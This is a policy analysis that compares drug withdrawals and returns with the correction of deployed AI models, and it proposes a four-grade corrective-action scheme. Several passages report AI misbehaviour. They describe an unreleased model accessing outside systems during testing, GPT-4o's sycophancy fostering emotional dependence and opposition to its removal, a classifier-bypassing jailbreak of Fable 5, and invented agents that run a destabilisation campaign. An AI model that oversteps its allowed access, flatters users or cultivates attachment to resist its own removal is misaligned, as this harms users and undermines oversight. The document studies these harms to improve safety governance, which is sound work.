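On 23 March 2000 Janssen announced that it would stop marketing cisapride, a heartburn drug, in the United States on 14 July. The FDA had received 341 reports of heart rhythm problems in users, 80 of them fatal. The 16 weeks' notice gave patients and doctors time to choose another treatment, but it also meant that people kept taking a drug with a known risk of death during that time. After 14 July, patients who met strict medical criteria could still get cisapride through a limited-access programme.

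Regulators don't always allow a transition. The FDA refused one for Makena, whose patients had little to lose medically from a quick withdrawal.

### Alosetron, 2000 to 2002

Alosetron, sold as Lotronex, slows the movement of stools through the bowel. The FDA approved it in February 2000 for women with irritable bowel syndrome whose main symptom was diarrhoea. By November the agency knew of at least 49 cases of ischaemic colitis, in which reduced blood flow damages the intestine, and 21 cases of serious complications from constipation, according to the FDA's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information*. Some patients needed surgery, and some died.

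On 28 November the manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, met the FDA and withdrew the drug. In its notice, the FDA (2000) advised patients to discuss alternatives with their doctors, but some had none that worked. Many wrote to the agency. Woodcock (2000), its head of drugs, replied in *Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock* that the FDA had offered a restricted programme that would have kept alosetron available to severely affected patients. The company chose to withdraw the drug instead, and also declined to supply it as an investigational treatment.

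Drug Topics' *FDA approves restricted marketing of alosetron* credits a strong patient outcry for the drug's return, which it calls unprecedented. Patients' letters were good evidence that alosetron helped some people when nothing else did, but not that it was safe, because patients who had died could not write and those who had lost part of their bowel were unlikely to campaign for the drug.

The FDA therefore asked for all the clinical trial data, which the company, by then GlaxoSmithKline, submitted in December 2001. FDA's *Lotronex Tablets (alosetron hydrochloride)* explains that the data confirmed the benefit for women with debilitating symptoms and allowed a better estimate of the risk. About 1 woman in 350 would develop ischaemic colitis within six months, and about 1 in 1,000 would have serious constipation. Nobody knew the risk of colitis after six months, its cause, or which women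 were most likely to get it.

In June 2002 the FDA approved the drug's return anyway, while acknowledging that patients might die. Because it could not identify women at low risk, it restricted alosetron to those with the most to gain, whose severe symptoms had lasted at least six months and had not responded to other treatment. Doctors had to enrol in a programme, attest that they could recognise the complications, and put a sticker on each prescription. Patients signed an agreement to stop the drug immediately if they became constipated, and to stop after four weeks if it didn't help. The company had to monitor prescriptions, survey patients and study the causes of the colitis.

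The FDA made the training voluntary and dropped the stickers in 2016. It ended the special programme in 2023, according to *A Review of Pharmacologic and Non-Pharmacologic Therapies*, but kept the warnings on the label. Reports of the complications had been stable since 2002, which alone would be weak evidence because fewer people were taking the drug in later years, so the rate could still have been rising. But the FDA also analysed new users in a large health database from 2016 to 2020 and found a rate of colitis consistent with the label.

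### Natalizumab, 2005 to 2006

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis by keeping certain immune cells out of the brain. The FDA approved it in November 2004. Its manufacturer withdrew it in February 2005 after three patients in clinical trials developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a viral brain infection that usually causes death or severe disability. *Anti-Integrin Therapy for Multiple Sclerosis* reports that two of them died. The FDA also halted the drug's trials.

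The withdrawal left patients without Tysabri (natalizumab), which was about twice as effective as the available alternatives at preventing relapses, according to California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri*. It also produced unusually good data on what happens when patients stop taking the drug. *Disease activity return during natalizumab treatment interruption in patients with multiple sclerosis* (O'Connor, Goodman and colleagues, 2011) analysed 1,866 trial patients and found that their disease became active again, peaking four to seven months after they stopped.

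It is less clear whether stopping makes the disease worse than it was before treatment. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* notes that the large trials found a return to the old level, while several small studies found a rebound beyond it, perhaps in 10–40% of patients. A long gap before the next treatment may make a rebound more likely. *Quantification of γδ T cells and HLA-DR+ NK cells* describes a trial, begun in 2014, that tested whether patients who had been stable on natalizumab for at least five years could safely stop. The researchers ended recruitment for ethical reasons when a significant portion of the first 15 patients had severe relapses.

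To decide whether the drug could return, the FDA needed to know whether doctors had missed other infections. Specialists re-examined about 3,100 people who had received natalizumab in trials and found no further cases. They put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over an average of 18 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000. The FDA let a trial resume in February 2006, and in March its advisers voted unanimously to recommend returning the drug to the market with mandatory registration and follow-up.

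The agency approved this on 5 June 2006. Under the conditions in FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*, natalizumab was generally limited to patients for whom other treatments had failed, and they could not combine it with other drugs that alter the immune system. Only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could handle it. Each patient needed a brain scan before the first dose, then an assessment at three months, at six months and every six months after that, with reports to the manufacturer. FDAnews (2006) reported that an official acknowledged there would be more deaths.

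The early estimate of the risk was too low for long-term use. *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab* gives an incidence of 4.08 per 1,000, above the original interval. But researchers also learned which patients were at greatest risk. *Immunological Aspects of Approved MS Therapeutics* puts the rate below 0.1 per 1,000 for patients without antibodies to the virus, and as high as 23 per 1,000 for those with antibodies, earlier immunosuppressant treatment and more than two years on natalizumab. Doctors could then steer the patients at greatest risk to another drug, which they have never been able to do with alosetron.

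The monitoring programme was slow to use this knowledge. *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* criticises it for not requiring doctors to report antibody results, even though the programme's purpose was to identify patients at increased risk.

### GPT-4o is removed, restored and retired

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. The company presented this as an upgrade, whereas it had presented the April rollback as the correction of a fault. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers.

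In late September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which model the user had selected. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It added that newer models offered more control over tone and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

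The 0.1% figure understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because the total includes free users, who couldn't. If 1 user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Even 0.1% could be a lot of people, since it amounts to 100,000 for every 100 million daily users.

OpenAI added that nothing was changing for now in its API, the interface developers use to connect their own software. But on 17 February it removed the API version that had tracked ChatGPT's GPT-4o. Wu notes that the latest dated snapshot still available was from November 2024, so even technically skilled users could not return to the version they had lost. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some had already begun to build substitutes. A home-made chatbot on the API would probably lack ChatGPT's routing of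 sensitive conversations, so the retirement may have moved some of the most attached users to a less protected service.

### Studies of the users who protested

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the first wave of protest through 1,482 English-language posts made on X with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers coded every post. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, such as friendship or grief, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make demands about users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. Lai concludes that the way OpenAI made the change mattered as well as the change itself.

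The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's users. Wu's larger sample has 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, but it covers the same self-selected movement. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort the posts. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 31% its style and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Among posts with a specific demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% for access, and only about 1% for compensation or similar redress. These figures are provisional because Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, not of demands, using 200 posts and one human coder.

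Neither study measured whether losing the model harmed anyone. Do, Yuan and colleagues came closer in *Disrupted Companionship* (2026). They listed 30 times companies changed or ended an AI companion, including GPT-4o's withdrawal. For 19 of these, they collected 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after. They scored the text for signs of distress and used three unrelated forums, including one about films, to account for general trends.

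Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. Reactions tended to be worse when the change cut off the relationship and when the company gave users little help with the transition. Because the results describe forums rather than individuals, the scores could have risen without any change in users' health, since distressed users may have posted more while contented ones stayed silent. Two weeks is also too short to show whether the distress lasted. Still, the pattern across many platforms is better evidence of harm than the testimony of one movement. It is also relevant to corrective action, because safety or regulation was a reason for 15 of the 30 changes.

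### Attachment as a reason for care and as part of the hazard

This evidence could be read as a reason for companies to remove models more gently. Lai recommends archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they were warned in advance that an AI interaction would end, particularly if they were strongly attached. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of five forums for users of AI companions, proposes that companies give users a clear ending and guide them towards other people instead of another chatbot.

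The attachment can also be read as a symptom of the fault. OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. A member of its technical staff who posts as roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If so, loud protests may be a sign of a more harmful model, and a company that gives in to them keeps or restores the model because of its fault.

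The two readings conflict less than they seem to. A doctor who treats opioid dependence regards it as harmful and still lowers the dose gradually. Users' attachment to a model can likewise be a good reason both to end its use and to do so gradually. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) counts vulnerability to a product's discontinuation as a harmful trait of the companion itself, one that a developer should plan for before anyone becomes attached.

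The readings do conflict over how long the transition should last. GPT-4o stayed available for six months after its restoration, although OpenAI's own tests had found it much more sycophantic than GPT-5. Those months gave users time to adjust, but also time to become more dependent. Closing the model to new users would have prevented new attachments, and limiting daily use could have weakened existing ones. Character.AI, a companion service, also limited use before a withdrawal. After a 14-year-old user's suicide led to legal and regulatory pressure, it announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November, and it limited them to two hours a day until then. Some users still found the loss very distressing.

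### Business and security users

A business usually depends on how a particular model behaves in its own software. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), the security executive Alex Stamos argues that most companies cannot automatically switch to another provider, and that those with a fallback model have seldom tested it or adapted their prompts to it. Suppose a firm's software handles 10,000 documents a day and makes mistakes in 2% of them. If the untested fallback makes mistakes in 10%, the service stays up, but the number of documents with mistakes rises from 200 a day to 1,000.

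Companies get more time to prepare than consumers do. OpenAI gave developers about three months' notice that it would remove the API version of GPT-4o, but gave ChatGPT users 15 days. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a limited transition period in which organisations can turn some older models back on. Anthropic has promised in a published policy to give API customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model.

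Notice can still fail to inform customers who get a model through a reseller. The day after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, Patel (2026) asked in a Microsoft forum post, *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, whether a 31 March retirement date also applied to Microsoft's cloud service. Patel needed to switch models in time to keep a live system from going down.

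No notice period can cover an emergency, so a contract needs separate terms for emergencies. These could let the developer suspend a dangerous model immediately, but require the developer to name a fallback in advance, let customers test it, and refund them for lost service. Customers whose systems protect lives would also need to agree with the developer beforehand on whether they keep restricted access during the suspension.

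The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 did not test any of this thoroughly, because both models had been out for only three days. Security teams still lost a tool. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports Stamos explaining that code demonstrating a software flaw can help attackers but also helps defenders understand what to protect. According to an open letter he organised, other models could do what had alarmed the government. If so, defenders had substitutes for those tasks and lost only whatever else the suspended models did better, which nobody has measured.

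The order also affected customers who had never used either model. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Andrew Bloster of the security company Black Duck says security leaders are now wary of depending on AI services that can disappear from the market. Stamos expects more companies to keep an open-weight model as a backup. That protects them from a shutdown, but it also means no one can correct the backup centrally.

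### What a decision on return has to answer

Stamos compares the suspended models with a grounded aircraft. When US regulators ground a Boeing plane, Boeing knows why and what it must do to get the plane flying again. The two drug returns suggest which questions a decision to restore an AI model has to answer. The table applies those questions to GPT-4o's restoration, although OpenAI had not described the model's removal as a correction.

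| Question | Alosetron, 2002 | Natalizumab, 2006 | GPT-4o, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cause known? | No | The virus was known, but not why only some patients fell ill | Partly, from the April rollback |
| Has anyone tested a fix? | There was no fix; trial data confirmed the benefit | There was no fix; a re-examination looked for missed cases | The model came back without an announced fix |
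| How much risk remains? | About 1 in 350 for colitis over six months | About 1 in 1,000 for PML | A sycophancy score, but no estimate of harm |
| Who may use it, and how? | Severely ill women, through enrolled doctors | Registered patients, mostly after other treatments failed | Paying subscribers; routing of sensitive chats from September |
| Who watches for further harm? | The company, with FDA review | The company, with regular patient checks and reports to the FDA | No dedicated public programme |

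Both drugs returned to the market with their faults unrepaired. The FDA accepted that because it could state the risk, limit use to patients who would benefit enough, and require monitoring. Restricting a model to paid subscribers does none of this, and it may even select for the wrong group, since the people most attached to a model are probably the most willing to pay for it.

An AI developer can often attempt a real fix, so it should have to show that the fix works on more than the reported failures. If the developer doesn't know the cause, the model needs to return under tighter conditions, as the FDA required for alosetron. The developer could also bring the model back in stages. For example, natalizumab returned to a trial four months before it returned to the market, and Mythos 5 returned to trusted partners before Fable 5 returned to the public.

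A staged return catches common faults better than rare ones. If a returned model seriously harms 1 user in 10,000 and the first stage has 10,000 users, there is a 37% chance that none of them is harmed (0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37). Monitoring therefore has to continue after the full return, and the conditions have to change when it finds something new. With natalizumab, doctors learned to identify the patients in most danger only after the drug was back in use.

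## What a graduated corrective-action scheme for AI would need

The leading AI developers have published safety frameworks that describe how they intend to handle their models' most dangerous abilities. These frameworks mainly cover whether to release a model. They contain much less on what a company must do when a deployed model no longer meets the conditions for its release.

### Developers' rules for models already in use

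Anthropic used to have the clearest rule. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, required stronger safeguards for models above certain capability thresholds, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. If Anthropic could not provide those safeguards immediately, it had to reduce the risk promptly in some other way. It could block certain answers, switch to a less capable model for a particular subject, or make its automated monitoring more sensitive. If none of this was enough, the company promised what amounted to a rollback, in which it would take the model out of deployment and replace it with one below the threshold.

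Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not require the company to withdraw a deployed model. Instead, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and explains whether their benefits justify their risks. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment.

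If the safeguards change from what a report described, Anthropic generally discloses this in a later report, which could be months away. It must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks, but not when a fault is discovered in a model already on the market. Under the policy, the company would "strongly consider" pausing deployment to make its models safer, which leaves the decision open.

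The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and management makes the final decision. According to The Decoder, OpenAI can re-evaluate a safety assessment when new data surfaces, so a deployed model could in principle lose its approval.

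In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. It had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during testing, as reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September the company gave a model, Astra, the higher "Critical" rating for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and so requires stronger safeguards. A jailbreak that defeats those safeguards would undermine the case for having such a model on the market.

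The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company can revise the safety case and the safeguards after release, but the framework sets no deadline for correcting a deployed model.

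### Rules and proposals from outside the companies

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a duty to withdraw. Companies that sign it, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did, define in advance how much systemic risk they will accept. If a model exceeds that limit, the company has to restrict, withdraw or recall it "as necessary", add safeguards and assess the risk again. After a serious incident, the company has to send the authorities follow-up reports at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. But each company sets its own limit, and "as necessary" provides no deadline and no criteria for choosing between a restriction and a recall.

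The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, proposed a stricter system in *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on the FDA's practice. Developers of the most capable models would have to prove the models safe at a series of approval gates, and scrutiny would continue after release. The regulator could examine the evidence itself, and mandatory fees from developers would help pay for this.

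In 2026, Leicht and Phillips-Robins report, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called for FDA-style approval of AI models. They warn that such licensing could stifle innovation. *Safe before sale* focuses on approval, so it leaves open most details of corrective action, such as how soon a developer must act and who closes the case.

The White House has so far settled for voluntary commitments. In September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that each company promised to set up its own safety-monitoring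 team and appoint an outside auditor by 31 December. Each is also to announce by that date how it will introduce controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments covers what a company must do if its auditor finds a fault in a deployed model. Amazon and Microsoft are also not signatories, though they resell other developers' models and would have to carry out part of any correction.

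In June 2026, after the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic made the closest thing to a commitment graded by severity. It said it would begin deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity, and that a team would monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. The weakness is that the measures depend on confirming severity, and the company and the government had just spent more than two weeks on a jailbreak whose severity they could not agree on.

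### A scheme with four grades

The scheme in the table is this reference's own synthesis, and no company or authority has adopted it. It covers any fault that threatens harm or breaks a published promise about how the model behaves. Grade 1 is the most serious. The developer must assign a provisional grade within 24 hours of credible evidence of a fault, and all other deadlines run from that assignment.

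| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reasonable probability of death or serious harm | Remote or unknown probability of death or serious harm | Temporary or reversible harm | Harm unlikely, but a broken promise |
| First measure | Within 6 hours | Within 48 hours | Within 5 days | In the next regular update |
| Minimum measure | Stop the affected function or version for everyone | Patch, then roll back or restrict unless tests show that the patch works | Patch | Ordinary correction |
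| Who is told, and when | Authority, resellers and those affected, within 24 hours | Authority and resellers within 72 hours; affected users within 7 days | Public notice within 15 days | Public change log |
| Who checks the fix | Outside testers, before the function returns | Outside testers, within 30 days | Staff who did not write the fix | The developer's usual tests |
| How the case closes | The authority closes it in writing, or states what is missing, within 30 days of the developer's request | The developer closes it after a good outside report and 30 days of monitoring, unless the authority objects | The developer closes it and publishes the test results | With the update |

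Most of the time limits come from existing rules. The 48-hour and five-day limits come from the UK's grades for defective medicines, and the reporting deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 15 days come from the California and New York laws. The six-hour limit is realistic for a hosted model, since Anthropic shut off Fable 5 in under five hours on a Friday evening.

The first two grades separate likely from unlikely serious harm, as the FDA does. The FDA's Class II covers both temporary harm and a remote chance of death, but the table gives temporary harm its own grade. The worst of the three estimates of harm (to users, through misuse and from the model's own actions) determines the grade. If two cases have the same grade, the one with more expected victims gets attention first.

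"Those affected" includes people who never used the model, such as the owner of a computer it broke into. For a jailbreak, the public notice describes the risk and the correction, but only the authority, the testers and the companies that have to fix the same weakness receive the technique.

### Provisional grades

Credible evidence could be a conversation the developer can reproduce, a cluster of similar complaints or a report from an established researcher. The developer can't wait for certainty before assigning a grade, because the grade sets the deadline for acting. The FDA takes an average of 32 business days to classify the most serious device recalls, which is tolerable only because manufacturers have usually acted by then.

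Grades issued within a day will often be wrong, so they must be easy to change. Outside testers confirm or revise every provisional Grade 1 or 2 within five working days, and the developer reviews each open case at least every two weeks. Any member of the developer's response team can raise a grade. Lowering a Grade 1 or 2 requires the outside testers' agreement, because the developer usually saves money and avoids embarrassment when a grade is lowered.

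Fixed grades may not suit unfamiliar harms. Anthropic stopped listing specific controls for future levels of capability because it had found this "overly rigid". The table is less rigid because it fixes deadlines and notices but leaves much of the choice of remedy open. Its triggers also describe the harm rather than the mechanism, so a grader could have applied them to the sycophancy of April 2025 even though OpenAI's launch checks did not test for it.

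If a harm would be serious but nobody can estimate its likelihood, the fault goes into Grade 2 until someone can. Grade 2 could then fill up like the FDA's Class II, which contains 88% of device recalls, and no longer help anyone decide what to do first. Slow harms also remain a problem. If a model gradually makes people less able to manage without it, credible evidence may take years to appear, and no deadline starts until it does.

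### Companies that hide faults

A company can avoid a grade altogether by keeping quiet. Purely financially, this pays if

d × P < R

where *d* is the chance that someone discovers the fault anyway, *P* is what discovery would then cost the company, and *R* is the cost of reporting the fault at once. If reporting costs $5 million and being found out costs $50 million, silence pays whenever the chance of discovery is below 10%.

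An authority can lower *R* by not fining companies for faults they promptly report, and by making the consequences of reporting predictable. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that a developer that spotted a dangerous biological capability might hesitate to tell the government if no mechanism compelled it to. With the table in force, the developer would have to report and would know roughly what to expect.

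Employees can raise *d*. Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible breaches anonymously, gives them a choice of recipients and promises protection from retaliation. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports. A developer could extend such a channel to faults that are ungraded or graded too low.

Auditors can find faults that were graded too low by regrading a random sample. Suppose a company logs 200 faults in Grades 3 and 4 in a year, and 10 of them belong in a higher grade. Auditors who regrade 40 have about a 90% chance of catching at least one of the 10, and finding one would justify checking the rest. But sampling can't reveal faults the company never logged. The company can probably still hide a fault that only a few employees know about and that leaves no trace outside the company.

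### Who does the checking

The outside checks need people who can test a frontier model, and regulators may not have them. Even the FDA, a long-established agency, often skips its audit checks because it lacks staff. Leicht and Phillips-Robins judge that neither the US government nor the existing outside evaluators are ready to test models at scale, even before release.

The table limits the work by reserving outside checks for Grades 1 and 2. If ten developers each logged 200 faults a year and 2% fell into those grades, there would be 40 outside checks a year, which a small field of specialists could handle. At 90%, there would be 1,800. The scheme is therefore workable only if most faults turn out to be minor or well understood, and nobody yet knows whether they are.

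Some of the specialists already work inside the companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors who already have access could start checking a fix within days, without first negotiating a contract.

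These assessors work by invitation, though, and a company is unlikely to keep inviting people who embarrass it. Anthropic's policy addresses this danger by ruling out outside reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and teams whose success depends entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies. A stronger arrangement would combine these exclusions with the fees proposed in *Safe before sale*. Developers would pay into a common fund, and the authority would choose the testers for each case. The FDA gets close to half of its budget from industry fees, so such funding is workable, but the agency is still short of recall staff. The staffing objection still holds until there are more qualified testers.

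### What has to be in place beforehand

To meet a six-hour deadline, a developer must already have kept earlier snapshots and tested them regularly, including for faults discovered after their release. Without those tests, a rollback may bring back the same fault in a milder form, as happened with GPT-4o. The developer also has to know which tools and memory formats still work with each snapshot.

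The fallback model needs enough computing capacity to handle the usual traffic. If it takes 30% more computing per answer than the model it replaces, the same machines can serve only about 77% of that traffic (1 ÷ 1.3). The developer then has to keep spare machines or decide in advance which customers will lose access. Developers will be tempted to skimp on this capacity because other safety measures need computing power too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring alone adds about 20% overhead.

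The developer also needs a register of where each version runs, whether in its own apps, through its API, at resellers or internally. Research systems are already becoming easier to stop. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes a mechanism that stops a model's output in OpenAI's research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction. It would be harder to stop a model that quickly once thousands of other firms have built it into their products, because the developer may not know which of those products people rely on for safety.

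The scheme would need a **named decision-maker** who can act outside office hours. OpenAI patched GPT-4o late on a Sunday, and the order against Fable 5 arrived on a Friday evening. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the chain of command with an invented case in which a developer lets customers send more prompts per hour. Agents built on the model then run a destabilisation campaign against a small country and steal trade secrets. The head of the security team takes the matter to the company's chief information security officer, and they follow an existing plan for this kind of incident, restoring the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers.

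Under the four-grade scheme, the person on duty should be able to order the first measure without waiting for the chief executive's approval. The chief executive could reverse it, but only by giving written reasons that the outside testers can read.

**Contracts.** Customers have to agree to these interruptions in advance, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing the developer's right to restrict a model into contracts. A reseller's contract should also require it to apply the same measure by the same deadline and to pass on notices. Otherwise, a fault could be corrected in the developer's app but remain on a cloud service.

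### Rivals who don't stop

Anthropic cites competition as the reason for the 2026 rewrite of its policy. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. The policy therefore commits Anthropic to delays mainly when it has a clear lead or when its competitors also have strong safety measures. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

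The argument is stronger for long pauses in development than for corrective actions, most of which are short and narrow. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in about a day, and nothing suggests that it lost its market position as a result. Companies sometimes stop for longer despite competition. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. But Anthropic chose the terms of the pause and could end it on its own.

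A correction by one company may also achieve little if its rivals' models have the same fault, because attackers can switch to those models. The authority should therefore report every Grade 1 or 2 jailbreak to the other developers, who would have to test their own models by the same deadline. This would protect the public better and remove most of the advantage of being slow, but only where the authority has power over all the main competitors. Foreign developers outside its reach could still gain from being slow, especially when a Grade 1 fault takes months to repair.

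### Appeals and political pressure

The authority in such a scheme could use its power against companies it dislikes. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note reports of frequent personality clashes between Anthropic and the Trump administration, and suspect that approval in an arbitrary process could depend as much on good relations as on safety. They also expect that if civilian agencies lack the capacity, the work will pass to intelligence agencies and the military, which tend towards secrecy.

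An appeal route would limit abuse of the scheme. An authority that imposes or raises a grade should have to name the trigger in the table and summarise its evidence in writing. The developer, or a customer who has lost service, could appeal to an independent panel, which would hear the case within 10 days, as the law provides for device makers. A Grade 1 measure would stay in force during the appeal. The panel would publish its decision but withhold details that could help an attacker. Any measure would lapse after 45 days unless the authority justified it again.

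This makes political use of the scheme visible and more difficult, but it can't stop a government from using another power instead. As long as officials can restrict a model through export controls, they can avoid the grades, the panel and the published reasons. Only legislation can prevent this, so the objection still applies to any voluntary version of the scheme.

### The GPT-4o update

The scheme would have changed little in the first five days. If the time limit for a provisional grade had started on Friday 25 April 2025, when the update had reached all users, OpenAI would have had until Saturday to grade the fault. Grade 2 fits best because the fault could plausibly have caused serious harm, but there was no estimate of how likely that was. The first measure would have been due on Monday. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began the rollback on Monday, so it would have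 taken the required minimum measure on time.

The scheme would have changed what happened after the rollback. By about 3 May, OpenAI would have had to write directly to the people who had used the faulty version, since its blog posts would not have been enough. Outside testers would have examined the restored version within 30 days and probably found it still sycophantic, as OpenAI's own comparison with GPT-5 later suggested, so the case would have stayed open. That would not have guaranteed a better model before August, but the public would have known that the rollback had only partly fixed the fault.

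The grade is disputable, because a grader who focused on users in crisis could have chosen Grade 1. OpenAI would then have had six hours to stop the new version, and its two days of observation would have been far too long. Settling the grade would require data on how often conversations with such users end badly. The scheme also would not have prevented the launch, because it applies only once a product is in use, and the testers had their doubts before then.

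### The Fable 5 bypass

Amazon's report included a working demonstration of an exploit, and Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, one of the best hacking tools. With no agreed tests yet, a provisional Grade 1 would have been defensible. Under that grade, Anthropic would have had to stop the affected function within six hours for everyone, including Americans. Users could have kept using the model for writing, research and most other work.

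Stopping only one function would have been hard because the bypass worked by exploiting the classifier's failure to recognise certain requests as dangerous, so Anthropic could not have relied on the same classifier to pick them out. It could have used a much cruder filter to block all requests to examine code for flaws, or made the existing classifier more sensitive. Fable 5 already had a wide "safety margin", meaning that its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, and widening that margin would have disrupted ordinary programming. If neither approach had blocked the technique in a quick test, the minimum measure would have been a full suspension, which is what happened.

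The main difference would have come within five working days, when outside testers would have tried the same prompts on weaker models. If they had confirmed Anthropic's later finding that such models could produce the same demonstration, the fault would have dropped to Grade 4, because a safeguard had not worked as promised but its failure gave attackers almost nothing new. Full service could have returned around 22 June, about nine days earlier than it did. Mythos 5 would have stayed available to its trusted users throughout, since the fault concerned safeguards that it largely lacked.

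The scheme would not help if the government's real concern was something other than the bypass. Officials may have objected to any foreign access to a model this capable, even with perfect safeguards. Grading faults can't settle who should be allowed to have a capability. Secret evidence poses a similar problem, because the outside testers can't assess it.

### A dangerous open-weight release

Microsoft took down the weights of WizardLM-2 within a day because it had skipped a toxicity test. This mild fault would probably have been Grade 4. The scheme would have required Microsoft to run the missing test and record the result in a public change log, but not to take the weights down within a day.

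Suppose a developer releases the weights of a much more capable model, and a week later a researcher shows that it can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen. This is clearly a Grade 1 case. Within six hours the developer removes the download page, asks other websites to delete their copies and tells cloud companies to stop running the model. Within 24 hours it informs the authority. If 20,000 people have downloaded the weights and 95% of them delete their copies, 1,000 people still have the weights and can make more copies.

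Some controls still work on those copies. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in safeguards, but that controls outside the model, such as those of a commercial hosting platform, can persist. A cloud company could therefore refuse to run the model, but someone with suitable hardware of their own could keep running it.

The developer could meet every deadline in the table without satisfying the condition for closing the case, because no fix reaches the remaining copies. The authority would have to rely on defences outside the model. For software flaws, a few weeks' warning may be enough, since defenders can patch their systems. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that vaccines, stocks of protective equipment and systems for detecting pathogens take much longer to prepare.

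The grades are more useful for open weights if the developer applies them before release. Testers would remove the safeguards, look for the worst the model can do and grade that as if the model were already in use. A provisional Grade 1 would stop the release while there was still only one copy to control.
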